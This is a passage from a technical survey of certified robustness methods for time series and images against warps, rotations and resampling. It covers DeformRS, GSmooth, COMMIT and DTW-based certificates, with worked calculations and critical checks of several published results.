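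For example, let v(t) = 3 sin(2πt/128), so that the attack moves parts of the signal by up to 3 samples. The slope of v is at most 0.147. If the defender delays the signal by 8 samples, the bound on the timing error is 1.18 samples, and the true maximum is 1.17. This error moves the running sine by about 1.3 in l_2 norm, twice the earlier radius of 0.64, so the jitter certificate in the example could not cover the error from even this gentle warp. Developers can reduce the error with slower warps or smaller random delays, and can treat what remains as an additive error, like the interpolation errors in the next section. Liu and colleagues take a different approach for anomaly detection, certifying a DTW distance, which needs no parameters for the warp.

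### Timing jitter

A sampling clock that ticks slightly early or late causes timing jitter. The device stores x(i + δᵢ) instead of x(i), where δᵢ is the timing error of sample i. Jitter therefore has one parameter per sample, but its errors don't accumulate as those of a speed change do.

For this reason, ordinary smoothing handles small timing jitter fairly well. A small timing error changes a sample by roughly the error times the signal's slope. For the running sine, with 32 samples per cycle, the radius of 0.64 covers every pattern of timing errors of up to about 0.4 samples each. A sine with 8 samples per cycle is four times as steep, so the limit falls to about 0.1.

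Smoothing over the timing itself is harder. The defender wants to read the signal at i + δᵢ + εᵢ, where εᵢ is a random timing error that the defender adds. But the device stored only the displaced samples, and interpolating between them does not recover the signal at that time.

### DeformRS

*DeformRS* (Alfarra, Bibi and colleagues, 2021) applies smoothing to the positions at which a classifier reads an image. Both versions of the method translate directly to positions in time.

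The first version uses a free displacement field. It adds independent Gaussian noise to both coordinates of every pixel position, reads the image at the new positions by interpolation, and takes the vote. The image counterpart of timing jitter, this method yields the familiar certificate

‖ψ‖₂ ≤ (σ/2) · (Φ⁻¹(p_A) − Φ⁻¹(p_B)),

where ψ lists the displacements of all the pixels. With uniform noise between −λ and λ, the condition becomes ‖ψ‖₁ ≤ λ(p_A − p_B). The proof limits how steeply the vote share can change as the positions move.

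The free version covers any deformation, including one that affects only a small patch, but the deformation must be tiny. Alfarra and colleagues report a certified accuracy of about 90% on MNIST and 60% on CIFAR-10 at a radius of 2 pixels. This radius applies to the displacements of all pixels taken together, so moving a whole CIFAR-10 picture by 2 pixels, which displaces 1,024 positions, requires a radius of 2 × √1,024 = 64. The paper's formula gives about 45, which is too low. For a time series of 128 samples, a free field with σ = 0.5 samples and p_A = 0.9 would cover a delay of the whole series by only 0.057 samples.

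The second version describes the displacement field with a few parameters, such as an angle or a change of size, and adds the noise to those instead. The radius then applies to the parameters. Alfarra and colleagues also certified affine deformations, which have six parameters and combine rotation, resizing, shearing and translation. With networks trained for these deformations, they certified 50% of CIFAR-10 images against every combination of a rotation of up to 10°, a size change of up to 20% and a translation of up to about 5 pixels.

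They then used fields built from slow cosine waves with eight coefficients, which produce smooth ripples. A few cosines would also naturally describe a smooth time warp. At a radius of 0.2 in these coefficients, certified accuracy was 90% on MNIST and 80% on CIFAR-10. The effect of such a radius on a picture is hard to describe in words, and the paper shows examples of certified deformations instead.

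The next table compares results for single deformations with those that Alfarra and colleagues list for the method of Li and colleagues. The range for size is ±20% on CIFAR-10 and ±15% on ImageNet.

| Deformation | CIFAR-10, Alfarra | CIFAR-10, Li | ImageNet, Alfarra | ImageNet, Li |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rotation within ±10° | 91.8% | 63.8% | 39.0% | 33.0% |
| Change of size | 90.3% | 58.4% | 42.8% | 31.0% |
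| Translation by up to 5 pixels | 88.8% | 84.8% | 48.2% | 63.3% |

The 39% for rotations on ImageNet matches the results listed for a network trained and smoothed with uniform angles between −108° and 108°. With noise this wide, certifying 10° requires a vote share of only 55%. The same classifier was right on 40% of unrotated pictures, so certification lowered the figure by one percentage point, and the rest of the gap to 100% comes from the network's low accuracy. Another row of the same results cannot be right as printed, because it lists certificates for rotations of up to 180° with noise of up to 90°, and the radius λ(p_A − p_B) cannot exceed the noise limit λ.

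The method did worse than its competitor on translation. Alfarra and colleagues attribute this to the training of the ImageNet network, which classified only about 52% of untranslated images correctly.

### Whether DeformRS covers deformed inputs

The theorem seems to certify almost any deformation, including those that are not resolvable, because it defines the attack differently. It adds the attacker's parameters to the defender's noise, then interpolates the original image once at the resulting positions. The two changes therefore combine by definition, so the proof does not require a family of deformations that is closed under composition.

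The theorem does not cover the situation a deployed classifier usually faces. The input, such as a rotated picture or a delayed recording, arrives already deformed, and the defender applies random changes to it without access to the original. The base classifier then receives an input that has been deformed and interpolated twice.

In the earlier four-sample example, every single shift of (4, 0, 0, 0) gets class A, so a DeformRS certificate for shifts is true as the theorem states it. But if the input series is already shifted by half a sample, the smoothed classifier returns B, so a user would be wrong to read the certificate as a guarantee about shifted inputs.

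The deployed case differs from the theorem in two ways. First, deforming stored samples requires interpolation unless they move by a whole number of samples. Second, the parameters of successive deformations may not add, even on a continuous signal. Delays and rotation angles add, but DeformRS measures resizing by the scale factor minus one, so two 10% enlargements give a factor of 1.21, while adding their parameters gives 1.20. Using the logarithm of the factor would remove this discrepancy for changes in size and speed. For general smooth warps with displacements u and v, the discrepancy is v(t + u(t)) − v(t).

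Alfarra and colleagues describe an attacker who can alter only the parameters of the deformation. They concede that theirs is "a more relaxed version of certification" than one for inputs that arrive deformed, and say the methods of Fischer and colleagues and Li and colleagues are not directly comparable, a caveat that applies to the comparison in the table. For rotation and resizing, Li and colleagues prove a stronger statement because they bound the interpolation error, but their method took 462 seconds to certify rotations on CIFAR-10, while DeformRS took 12.

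The weaker statement fits some uses. Alfarra and colleagues mention simulators, where an attacker sets an object's pose and the program then renders the picture. The defender's noise can enter the same rendering step, so the two changes add. A test bench that can replay an analogue signal allows something similar for time series. If the defender can randomise the sampling times on each replay, the clock's error and the random error add before the device takes a reading, and the theorem for free displacement fields applies exactly.

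## Resampling error in sampled signals

Delaying a recording by half a sample or playing it 10% faster requires interpolation between the stored samples. The resampling error is the difference between the interpolated result and the result of applying the same transformation to the continuous signal. This error is often small, but it prevents successive transformations from combining exactly, as the certificates for delay and speed require.

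Playing a continuous signal at 0.8 times its normal speed, and then playing the result 1.25 times as fast, restores the original because the two factors multiply to 1. Doing the same to a sampled signal with linear interpolation can leave an error. For example, a signal may have the samples (0, 0, 4, 0, 0) at times 0 to 4. Slowing it down means reading it at times 0, 0.8, 1.6, 2.4 and 3.2, which gives (0, 0, 2.4, 2.4, 0). Speeding this up again gives (0, 0.6, 2.4, 0.6, 0), if zeros follow the last sample. The peak has fallen from 4 to 2.4, and the result is 1.81 away from the original in l_2 norm.

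If an attacker slows the recording to 0.8 times its speed and the defender draws a speed factor of 1.25, the base classifier receives this flattened series, which no single speed change of the original produces. The exact certificate for continuous signals therefore fails for stored signals, as it did with half-sample shifts.

The size of the error depends mainly on how smooth the signal is. Two half-sample shifts of the running sine, which has 32 samples per cycle, differ from one whole-sample shift by 0.077 in l_2 norm. For a sine of the same amplitude and length with 8 samples per cycle, the difference is 1.17, about 15 times as large. Recording at a higher rate therefore helps, as does starting the base classifier with a low-pass filter.

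### Fractional delays that add exactly

Fourier interpolation is an alternative to linear interpolation for delaying a stored signal. Any series of T samples is a sum of sine waves that each complete a whole number of cycles in the window, and Fourier interpolation delays each wave by shifting its phase. A delay of s samples shifts the phase of the wave with k cycles by 2πks/T. These shifts add, so two delays of half a sample equal one delay of a whole sample.

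For example, delaying (3, 1, −1, 1) by half a sample gives (2.41, 2.41, −0.41, −0.41), and delaying it by another half gives (1, 3, 1, −1), which is the original shifted by one sample. For such signals, the delay certificate σ · Φ⁻¹(p_A) also holds for delays that include fractions of a sample.

The signal must repeat after the window, because the method treats the end of the recording as joined to its beginning. It must also contain no frequency at or above half the sampling rate, because a delay can erase a component at exactly half that rate. For example, (1, −1, 1, −1) is the fastest pattern that a series of four samples can hold. Delaying it by half a sample puts every sampling time on a zero crossing, so the series becomes (0, 0, 0, 0), and no further delay can recover the pattern. The same happens in any series with an even number of samples. A developer can avoid this by removing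 that component from every input.

Speed changes have no such exception, because a sped-up signal no longer fits a whole number of cycles into the window, and its highest frequencies may exceed what the samples can represent.

### Bounding the error for typical inputs or for one input

Fischer and colleagues keep the random transformation parameter and bound the mismatch. Let T_γ be the attacker's transformation and T_β the defender's, both including interpolation. The mismatch is

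ε(β, γ, x) = T_β(T_γ(x)) − T_(β+γ)(x).

If the l_2 norm of the resampling error never exceeds E, a base classifier whose prediction provably stays the same within distance E will classify the series transformed twice and the series transformed once identically. The parameter certificate then holds again. Adding an inner layer of ordinary smoothing, as in the speech experiment, produces such a base classifier. The guarantee then depends on which inputs the bound E covers.

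For a distributional guarantee, the developer estimates E before deployment. The developer draws training images and random values of β, and uses interval arithmetic to bound the worst error over all permitted attacks γ. The developer then sets E slightly above the errors found and uses fresh samples to estimate q_E, the share of images for which the bound holds in at least 99.9% of the random draws. The certificate subtracts the remaining 0.1% from p_A, which barely weakens the guarantee. A new image from the same source has a valid bound with probability q_E.

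A larger E covers more inputs but demands more of the inner layer. On ImageNet, the choice of E had these effects on certified accuracy for rotations of up to 30°:

| Bound E | Share of images covered (q_E) | Certified accuracy at 30° |
|---|---|---|
| 0.95 | 75% | 12% |
| 1.20 | 97% | 9% |
| 1.35 | 99% | 6% |

The group can also compute a separate E for each test image. The average bound on CIFAR-10 then falls from 0.55 to 0.34, and certified accuracy for rotations within ±10° reaches 37%. This calculation needs the unrotated image, so it can measure the classifier's robustness on a test set but cannot certify an input that is already rotated.

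An individual guarantee has to work from the received input x′ alone, so the method computes a set that contains every original that could have produced x′. Suppose that a time series has values between 0 and 1, an attacker delayed it by at most 0.2 samples, and one received value is 0.9. With linear interpolation, this value is a weighted average of the original sample, with a weight of at least 0.8, and its neighbour, with a weight of at most 0.2. The neighbour was at most 1, so the original sample was at least (0.9 − 0.2)/0.8 = 0.875. Repeating the calculation with the new limits for the neighbours narrows the intervals further, and Fischer and colleagues use ten passes. E must then cover the error for every original in the set.

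The distributional bound can fail unnoticed on an unusual input, such as a recording with sharper clicks than any in the training data. The individual bound accounts for such an input, but its intervals are often much wider than necessary. On MNIST images rotated by up to 10°, the smoothed classifier was right on 82%, and for 81% the group could prove that the unrotated original had the same class. For shifts of up to one pixel in each direction, the figures were 75% and 59%. Certification took about 25 seconds per image for rotations and about 34 for shifts. The main results with individual bounds are for MNIST, whose images are small and simple.

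### Covering the attack range with samples

Li and colleagues avoid composition altogether. They call a transformation φ differentially resolvable if a resolvable transformation ψ can turn any transformed version of x into any other:

φ(x, α) = ψ(φ(x, β), δ), where δ may depend on x, α and β.

This requirement is much weaker than resolvability because δ may depend on x. If ψ adds a series to its input, every transformation meets it, with δ equal to the difference between the two transformed versions. The difficulty is showing that δ is small.

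The method smooths with ordinary jitter and certifies a range of parameters from a to b in four steps:

1. Choose N evenly spaced parameters in the range and transform the input with each.
2. Find a bound M on the l_2 distance from any transformed input in the range to the nearest of these N versions.
3. Add jitter to each of the N versions, count the votes and compute the ordinary certified radius. Let R be the smallest of the N radii.
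4. Certify the whole range if the original's class wins at all N versions and M is below R.

The transformed versions of an input form a curve in the space of series. This procedure covers the curve with a chain of small balls, because a single ball covering it would be large enough to include signals from other classes.

For the bound M, Li and colleagues use two levels of sampling. They divide each gap between neighbouring parameters αᵢ and αᵢ₊₁ into n − 1 smaller steps and compute gᵢ(α), the squared distance between φ(x, α) and φ(x, αᵢ), at every step. They also derive a Lipschitz constant L, which limits how fast gᵢ can change with α. Between two neighbouring steps, gᵢ cannot rise far above the average of its values at the ends, so

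M² = max over all steps of min(average of gᵢ, average of gᵢ₊₁) + L · (b − a)/((N − 1)(n − 1)).

The bound is slightly looser than necessary, since half of the last term would be enough. Each of the N versions needs thousands of runs of the network, but the smaller steps need only resampling. On CIFAR-10 with N = 556 and n = 200, computing M took less than two seconds on average, and developers can reuse the result for any network.

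For rotation, L depends on each pixel's distance from the centre, because outer pixels move faster, and on how much neighbouring pixels differ. For a speed change anchored at the start of the signal, the sample's time t replaces this distance.

### An illustration with speed changes

The running sine example shows how the procedure would work for a time series. The numbers below are calculations, not experimental results. Let φ(x, c) be the stored sine played from its start at c times its original speed, with linear interpolation and a few extra samples stored beyond the window. The aim is to certify every speed factor from 0.98 to 1.02, using jitter with σ = 0.5.

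1. Choose the five factors 0.98, 0.99, 1.00, 1.01 and 1.02.
2. Divide each of the four gaps into 100 steps and resample the sine at every step. The largest distance to the nearest chosen version is about 0.59, roughly halfway between 1.01 and 1.02.
3. Allow for the factors between the steps. Neighbouring samples of the sine differ by at most 0.1951, and the squares of the times 0 to 127 sum to 690,880, so L = 2 × 0.01 × 0.1951² × 690,880, or about 526. With steps of 0.0001, this adds 0.053 to the squared distance and gives M = 0.63.
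4. Run the base classifier on, say, 10,000 noisy copies of each of the five versions. If the original's class reaches p_A = 0.9 every time, then R = 0.64. This is just above M, so the whole range is certified.

As when trying several widths, the developer should divide the permitted 0.1% chance of error among the five estimates of p_A.

With the same noise and vote share, a single ball around the original covered speed changes of only up to about 0.56%. The five balls, spaced 1% apart, cover changes of up to 2% in either direction, and 21 balls with the same spacing would cover up to 10%. The base classifier would have to recognise the noisy sine at all 21 speeds, so the developer should train it on speed changes as well as on noise.

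These distances assume that software changes the speed of a stored recording. If a motor runs fast before the sensor samples its vibration, the recording contains no interpolation and can differ from φ(x, c) by up to 0.04 in l_2 norm. Adding this to M would give a total larger than the radius, but with six evenly spaced factors instead of five, the total would stay within it. For a real signal, the developer would need other evidence of how smooth the signal is between samples.

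### Results for rotated and resized images

Li and colleagues certified 30.4% of their ImageNet test images against every rotation within ±30°, and 26.4% against size changes within ±30%. Fischer and colleagues' method reached 16% for the same rotation range. It covered only randomly chosen angles because computing the worst error over all angles took too long on large images.

With the noise used for rotation, the smoothed classifier was right on 46.2% of unrotated images, compared with 74.4% for an ordinary network. Under the strongest rotation attacks in the study, the smoothed classifier got 37.8% right and the ordinary network 37.0%. Smoothing therefore added a guarantee but hardly any measured robustness to rotation, and it lowered accuracy on unrotated images by 28 percentage points.

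The noise level σ matters more for rotation than for brightness or contrast. Certified accuracy for rotation was 9.8% at σ = 0.25, 30.4% at σ = 0.5 and 20.0% at σ = 1. When σ is small, the certified radii are too small to cover the gaps between the sampled angles.

Certification took roughly 200 to 2,000 seconds per ImageNet image, even though the routine stops drawing noisy copies at an angle as soon as the radius clearly exceeds M and stops processing the image at the first angle that fails.

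Unlike DeformRS certificates, this certificate covers attacked inputs in the form a deployed classifier receives. But the developer needs the original input to compute it, so Fischer and colleagues classify the method as giving only a distributional guarantee.

The approach can also allow for an attacker whose rotation deviates slightly from the formula. When the certificate also covered brightness changes of up to 20% and any additional error of l_2 norm up to 0.05, certified accuracy on ImageNet for rotations within ±30° fell only from 30.4% to 26.6%.

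### Replacing the transformation with a network

Li and colleagues' method needs a Lipschitz constant for each kind of transformation, and some transformations have no convenient formula from which to derive one. *GSmooth* trains a surrogate network to imitate the transformation instead. The surrogate has the form

τ(θ, x) = H(F₁(θ) + F₂(x)).

F₁ encodes the transformation parameter θ, F₂ encodes the input, and H turns the sum of the two codes back into an image. If the code of an attacked image always changed by the same amount as F₁, the parameters would add. Real transformations deviate from this, so the defender adds Gaussian noise to the parameter, with standard deviation σ₁, and to every coordinate of the code, with standard deviation σ₂.

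In the version used in practice, F₁ is linear and changes at a constant rate A₁. Let d be the largest difference, over all attacks in the range, between A₁ and the rate at which the code of the attacked image changes. The certified radius is

R = Φ⁻¹(p_A) / √(1/σ₁² + d²/σ₂²).

With d = 0, the radius is the usual σ₁ · Φ⁻¹(p_A). For σ₁ = 0.5, σ₂ = 0.1 and p_A = 0.9, it is 0.64 at d = 0, 0.45 at d = 0.2 and 0.13 at d = 1. More noise in the code would make up for a larger deviation but also make the images harder to classify.

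This radius applies to the surrogate, not to the real transformation. If the surrogate's output is within an l_2 distance ε of the true result for every attack in the range, a further theorem shows that the real radius exceeds R(1 − Aε), where A is a constant that depends on the slopes of the surrogate's layers. Measuring the surrogate on test images can suggest a value for ε, but the error may be larger between the tested parameters. Similarly, a search for d that misses the worst attack makes the radius too large.

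*GSmooth* reports certified accuracy after correcting for ε. On CIFAR-10 it reached 44.6% for zoom blur, 45.3% for pixelation and 25.0% for defocus blur. None of the methods it was compared with could certify these three transformations. For rotation and resizing, where formulas exist, the method of Li and colleagues did better. A comparable case in audio might be the distortion from lossy compression, which is easy to produce but hard to describe in a formula.

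### Deterministic verifiers

Unlike smoothing, deterministic verifiers give proofs with no chance of error. Most compute a set that contains every transformed version of the input, pass this set through the network layer by layer, and check that the correct class scores highest for everything in it.

The simplest such set gives each sample its own interval. If a sine may arrive up to one sample late, the intervals contain every correctly delayed sine, but also series in which each sample has a different delay. The verifier must then also prove robustness to a form of timing jitter, which is much harder. DeepG (Balunović and colleagues, 2019) uses linear bounds, which are tighter than intervals. Semantify-NN (Mohapatra and colleagues) expresses the transformation as extra network layers.

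The table compares the certified accuracy of these methods with that of smoothing-based methods. Li and colleagues gave the deterministic verifiers up to 1,000 seconds per image.

| Task | Li and colleagues | *GSmooth* | Fischer and colleagues | DeepG | Intervals |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, rotation ±50° | 97.4% | 95.7% | 82% | 85.8% (±30° only) | 6.0% (±30° only) |
| CIFAR-10, rotation ±10° | 70.6% | 65.6% | 37% | 62.5% | 20.2% |
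| CIFAR-10, rotation ±30° | 63.6% | – | 22% | 10.6% | 0.0% |
| MNIST, size ±30% | 97.2% | 95.9% | – | 85.0% | 16.4% |
| CIFAR-10, size ±30% | 58.8% | 54.3% | – | 0.0% | 0.0% |

(The 70.6% for CIFAR-10 is higher than the 63.8% that Alfarra and colleagues list for the same method and range.)

DeepG performs almost as well as smoothing for small rotations, but its bounds become too loose as the range widens. Its results also depend on computing time. For rotations of MNIST digits within ±30°, Fischer and colleagues cite 87% at 35 seconds per image, and 97% when the verifier runs longer to refine its bounds. Semantify-NN's highest figure on CIFAR-10 is 49.4%, but Li and colleagues list it for ±30° while *GSmooth* lists it for ±10°.

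VeriVis (Pei and colleagues, 2017) checks every image that a rotation can produce instead of bounding the set of them. This works if the software copies the nearest pixel rather than mixing neighbours, because the rotated image then changes at only a finite number of angles. On ImageNet, checking rotations within ±2° took 714 seconds per image.

Enumeration is more practical for short time series. If resampling copies the nearest sample, speed changes of up to 1% that keep the start fixed turn a series of 128 samples into only about 155 different ones, and a developer can run the base classifier on all of them. But copying the nearest sample distorts the signal more than linear interpolation does, and the result covers only attacks that resample this way.

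### Several sensors at once

Driving systems often combine a camera with LiDAR, a laser scanner that measures distances. *COMMIT* (Huang, Chu and colleagues, 2025) extended the covering method to such systems. The attack turns the car in front by up to 30° or changes its distance, which alters both the camera image and the laser points.

The two sensors measure different quantities, so each gets its own noise level, σ_x for the image and σ_p for the laser points. Each also has its own bound, M_x or M_p, on the distance to the nearest sampled version. The certificate depends on the combined gap

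D = √((M_x/σ_x)² + (M_p/σ_p)²).

The system outputs a confidence or a coordinate instead of a class, so the smoothed system returns the median output over the noisy copies. For any attack in the range, this median is at least the lowest Φ(−D) quantile among the sampled versions. When D = 1, that quantile is the 16th percentile. A machine monitor with a microphone and a vibration sensor could combine its two gaps in the same way.

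The pictures of the turned car come from CARLA, a driving simulator, and there is no formula for deriving a Lipschitz constant. Huang and colleagues assume instead that, within each small step of the angle, the scene changes most at the ends of the step. They check this on data but do not prove it. A reflection that appears briefly between two sampled angles would violate the assumption. Rotation required 600 steps with 1,000 noisy copies each, or 600,000 runs of the system per scene.

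They certified five systems in 62 simulated scenes. A detection counts if its confidence is at least 0.8, and a position counts if the predicted box and the true one overlap by at least half of their combined volume. The table shows the share of scenes certified for four of the systems.

| System | Sensors | Position, ±20° | Position, ±30° | Detection, ±30° |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MonoCon | camera | 0% | 0% | 75.8% |
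| SECOND | LiDAR | 100% | 0% | 0% |
| CLOCs | both | 69.4% | 53.2% | 50.0% |
| FocalsConv | both | 0% | 0% | 100% |

The fifth system, MVX-Net, also uses both sensors. Its printed certified detection rate for ±30°, 99.7%, cannot be right because it is higher than the 93.5% measured under attack.

Huang and colleagues conclude that systems with two sensors are more robust than those with one. For position, the two-sensor system CLOCs was more robust than the LiDAR system at ±30°, but at ±20° the LiDAR system was certified in every scene and CLOCs in only about two thirds. FocalsConv, which also uses two sensors, always detected the car, but the car's position could not be certified even at ±10°, so how a system combines its sensors matters at least as much as how many it has. When the distance to the car varied between 10 and 15 metres, only CLOCs had any certified positions, in 48.4% of the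 scenes.

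## Certificates in distances that let timing move

Smoothing over transformation parameters requires a formula for the warp, and in most families two warps do not combine exactly into another warp from the same family. A developer can instead keep ordinary Gaussian smoothing and restate its guarantee in terms of a distance that tolerates differences in timing. The certificate then covers every series within a certain distance of the input, whatever warp produced it. Liu and colleagues did this for the DTW distance and describe their certificate as the first of its kind.

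### The DTW distance

Dynamic time warping (DTW) pairs the samples of two series before comparing their values. The pairing starts with the first sample of each series and ends with the last sample of each. Each move advances by one sample in either series or in both, so one sample can be paired with several samples of the other series. The DTW distance is the smallest total difference over all such pairings.

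The peak in x′ = (0, 0, 0, 5, 0) comes one sample later and is slightly higher than the peak in x = (0, 0, 4, 0, 0). The l_2 distance between x and x′ is 6.4. The table shows the best pairing.

| | 1st pair | 2nd pair | 3rd pair | 4th pair | 5th pair | 6th pair |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Time in x | 1 | 2 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
| Time in x′ | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 5 |
| Value in x | 0 | 0 | 0 | 4 | 0 | 0 |
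| Value in x′ | 0 | 0 | 0 | 5 | 0 | 0 |
| Difference | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 |

The DTW distance is 1, all of it from the change in height. Belkhouja and colleagues chose DTW for their attacks partly because it is invariant to shift and scaling, but this can only refer to scaling of the time axis, since a change of gain increases the distance, as the higher peak does here.

Users normally limit how far apart paired times can be, because otherwise a fast heartbeat and a slow one could have a distance close to zero. With a warping window w, time i in one series can be paired only with times i − w to i + w in the other. The example needs w = 1.

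DTW has two common versions. One sums the absolute differences between paired values, and the other takes the square root of the sum of their squares. Both give 1 in the example, but the choice affects whether the published certificate is correct.

### Smoothing an anomaly score

An anomaly detector gives each segment x of a time series a score f(x) and raises an alarm if the score exceeds a threshold γ. Liu and colleagues' defence adds Gaussian noise to many copies of the segment, scores each copy and uses a percentile of the scores, by default the median.

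As with the median outputs in *COMMIT*, a percentile can change only by a limited amount when the input changes. If the l_2 distance between x and x′ is less than r, the median score at x′ lies between the Φ(−r/σ) and Φ(r/σ) quantiles of the scores at x. The alarm therefore stays on for every change with l_2 norm less than σ if the 16th percentile at x is above the threshold. Percentiles suit scores with no upper limit because a single extreme score can dominate an average.

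The median exceeds γ when more than half of the copies score above γ, so the certificate up to this point is the ordinary one for a two-class vote.

### From an l_2 radius to a DTW radius

The conversion uses the Keogh lower bound, which is quick to compute and never exceeds the DTW distance. For each time i, let U_i and L_i be the largest and smallest values of x between times i − w and i + w, which form an envelope around x. DTW must pair x′(i) with a sample of x from this time window, so the amount by which x′(i) falls outside the envelope adds to the distance under any pairing. The Keogh bound is the sum of these amounts. In the example with w = 1, only the value 5 leaves the envelope, by 1, so the bound is 1, which equals the DTW distance.

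A series can differ from x without leaving the envelope. At time i, the largest such difference is the slack

Δ_i = max(U_i − x(i), x(i) − L_i),

and the total slack is R = √(Σ Δ_i²). If the l_2 radius r is at most R, a series can lie outside the l_2 ball while staying inside the envelope. Its Keogh bound is then zero, and the method returns a DTW radius of zero. If r is larger than R, any series outside the ball has to leave the envelope somewhere, so its DTW distance is positive. The DTW radius e is the smallest Keogh bound that such a series can have.

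Because of this construction, the certificate only restates part of the ordinary l_2 guarantee in terms of DTW distance, which is more convenient. A warp that moves no part of the signal by more than w samples keeps it inside the envelope, so it changes the series by at most R in l_2 norm. The DTW radius is positive only if r exceeds R, and in that case the ordinary certificate already covers all these warps. It also covers every other series within DTW distance e, because the method chooses e so that they all lie inside the l_2 ball.

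For the running sine with 128 samples, R is about 1.66 with a warping window of one sample and about 7.2 with a window of four. Both values exceed the radius of 0.64 that ordinary smoothing gave with σ = 0.5 and a vote share of 0.9, so the DTW radius is zero in both cases. At the same vote share and for a wave of amplitude 1, a nonzero DTW radius would require σ above 1.3 with a window of one sample and above 5.6 with a window of four. Smoothing over the delay itself certified a delay of more than 10 samples.

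Liu and colleagues suggest that a tighter lower bound than Keogh's could give larger radii. It could, because many series inside the envelope have a positive DTW distance from x, while Keogh's bound is zero for all of them. But as long as the proof starts from an l_2 ball, no tighter bound can extend the guarantee beyond that ball.

The method does have practical advantages. It certifies the segment as received, without needing an original, and converting the radius takes almost no computing time once the detector has scored the noisy copies.

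### Checking the printed radius

The paper's proof looks for the series outside the l_2 ball that has the smallest Keogh bound. It uses up the slack at every time step and puts all of the remaining change at the step with the largest slack, M. This gives

e = √(M² + r² − R²) − M.

Whether this series is the worst case depends on the version of DTW. If the distance sums absolute differences, a change of a given total size moves the series furthest in l_2 norm when it all falls on one time step, and the formula is exact.

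If the distance is the root of the summed squares, the worst case spreads the change over all time steps in proportion to their slack. By the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, the l_2 distance between x and x′ is then at most R plus the Keogh bound, so the correct result is

e = r − R.

This is smaller than the printed radius whenever more than one time step has slack.

Suppose a segment of 50 samples rises by 0.02 per sample, the warping window is 4 and r = 1. Every time step has a slack of 0.08, so R is 0.57. The printed formula gives a DTW radius of 0.75, and the corrected one gives 0.43.

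One example shows that the difference matters. Advancing the ramp by four samples and adding 0.062 to every value raises each sample by 0.142. The new series is at an l_2 distance of 1.004 from the original, just outside the certified ball. In the version of DTW with squares, pairing each sample with the one four steps away shows that the distance is at most 0.53. The printed radius of 0.75 would therefore cover this series, although the l_2 certificate behind it does not. In the version with absolute differences, the distance is above 3, so the printed radius does not cover the series either and there is no contradiction.

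In the paper's proof, the Keogh bound is a sum of deviations, which fits the version with absolute differences. The extension to other norms treats the main result as the case p = 2, which fits the version with squares. The extension also gives an incorrect radius, (r^p − R_in^p)^(1/p), where R_in is the radius of the largest ball that fits inside the envelope. For the ramp and p = 2, this formula gives a radius of at least 0.99, which the same shifted ramp disproves.

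These checks are independent calculations, not a published correction, and the conference page for the paper by Liu and colleagues lists none. Anyone who measures DTW with squared differences should use r − R.

### Results on anomaly detection

Liu and colleagues tested three detectors, called COUTA, TimesNet and DeepSVDDTS, on eight datasets. By default, they used segments of 50 time steps, a warping window of 4, noise with σ = 0.5 and 1,000 noisy copies. The table shows some of the results. The F1 score combines the share of alarms that are correct with the share of anomalies found, and 1 is the best possible value. (The study uses a lenient version that counts a whole anomalous stretch as found once the detector flags any point in it.)

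| Dataset | Detector | Segments with a positive radius | Mean DTW radius | F1 without smoothing | F1 with smoothing |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| NIPS-TS-WATER | DeepSVDDTS | 99.46% | 0.189 | 0.512 | 0.513 |
| UCR-1 | DeepSVDDTS | 74.89% | 0.351 | 0.813 | 0.984 |
| NIPS-TS-SWAN | DeepSVDDTS | 71.05% | 0.227 | 0.740 | 0.744 |
| NIPS-TS-SWAN | TimesNet | 10.56% | 0.013 | 0.770 | 0.773 |
| NIPS-TS-CREDITCARD | COUTA | 99.86% | 0.232 | 0.192 | 0.003 |

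The high share of certified segments in the last row means little, because only 0.17% of the time steps in this test set are anomalous and the certified counts include segments that the detector gets wrong.

The paper attributes weak results on SWAN to its many channels (38) and the large variance of its data, which loosen the Keogh bound. This can't be the whole explanation, because the envelope depends only on the data, yet DeepSVDDTS certified nearly seven times as many SWAN segments as TimesNet. Unless the two detectors received differently scaled inputs, the difference must come from how consistently they score noisy copies.

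Whether a segment can be certified depends on its slack. With σ = 0.5 and 1,000 noisy copies that all get the same label, r is at most 1.23 at the usual 99.9% confidence. Over 50 time steps, R stays below this limit only if the root-mean-square slack is less than 0.17, about a third of the noise level. The method therefore mainly certifies segments that are almost flat compared with the noise.

A positive radius is harder to get for longer segments because R adds up slack over more time steps. For COUTA on SMD, a dataset of server measurements, the share of segments with a positive radius fell from 92.59% at 10 time steps to 41.05% at 200. For segments of 50 time steps, widening the warping window from 2 to 10 lowered the share from 82.75% to 71.05%.

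More noise usually gives larger radii, but it can make detection much worse. When σ rose from 0.5 to 2 on SMD, COUTA's mean radius grew from 0.083 to 0.456 while its F1 score fell from 0.624 to 0.315.

The largest radii in the study exceed what its sample size supports. A DTW radius can never exceed r, so 1,000 copies can support a radius of at most 2.46σ. The paper lists maximums of 2.347 at σ = 0.5 and 0.473 at σ = 0.1, both about 4.7σ. An l_2 radius that large requires a vote share above 99.9998%, which 1,000 copies cannot establish with any useful confidence. The mean radii may be less affected, depending on how many segments have such large values.

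The certified F1 score is a better measure for users. It counts a correct decision only if that decision holds for every input within a given DTW distance. The paper reports it separately for evasion attacks, which hide anomalies, and availability attacks, which trigger false alarms. On the SMAP dataset with σ = 1, COUTA's F1 score was 0.961 without an attack. Its certified F1 score against evasion attacks within a DTW distance of 0.2 was about 0.5.

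### Where the gain under attack comes from

The group also attacked COUTA with the method of Belkhouja and colleagues, allowing a DTW distance of up to 1.0. The next table shows the F1 scores and the mean certified radius from the main experiment. The "l_p defence" is a smoothing defence with an ordinary norm certificate.

| Dataset | Mean DTW radius | No defence, no attack | No defence, attacked | l_p defence, attacked | DTW defence, attacked |
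|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MSL | 0.057 | 0.896 | 0.694 | 0.672 | 0.784 |
| SMD | 0.083 | 0.575 | 0.253 | 0.392 | 0.464 |
| NIPS-TS-WATER | 0.070 | 0.516 | 0.240 | 0.423 | 0.525 |
| UCR-1 | 0.177 | 0.682 | 0.084 | 0.761 | 0.948 |

The permitted attack is 6 to 18 times the mean certified radius, so the certificate does not cover most of these attacked segments. (Liu and colleagues give the average certified radius as 0.5, well above all of COUTA's mean radii at this noise level.) The scores therefore measure the smoothed detector's empirical robustness to one attack. Liu and colleagues nevertheless conclude that guarantees matched to DTW are essential for an effective defence.

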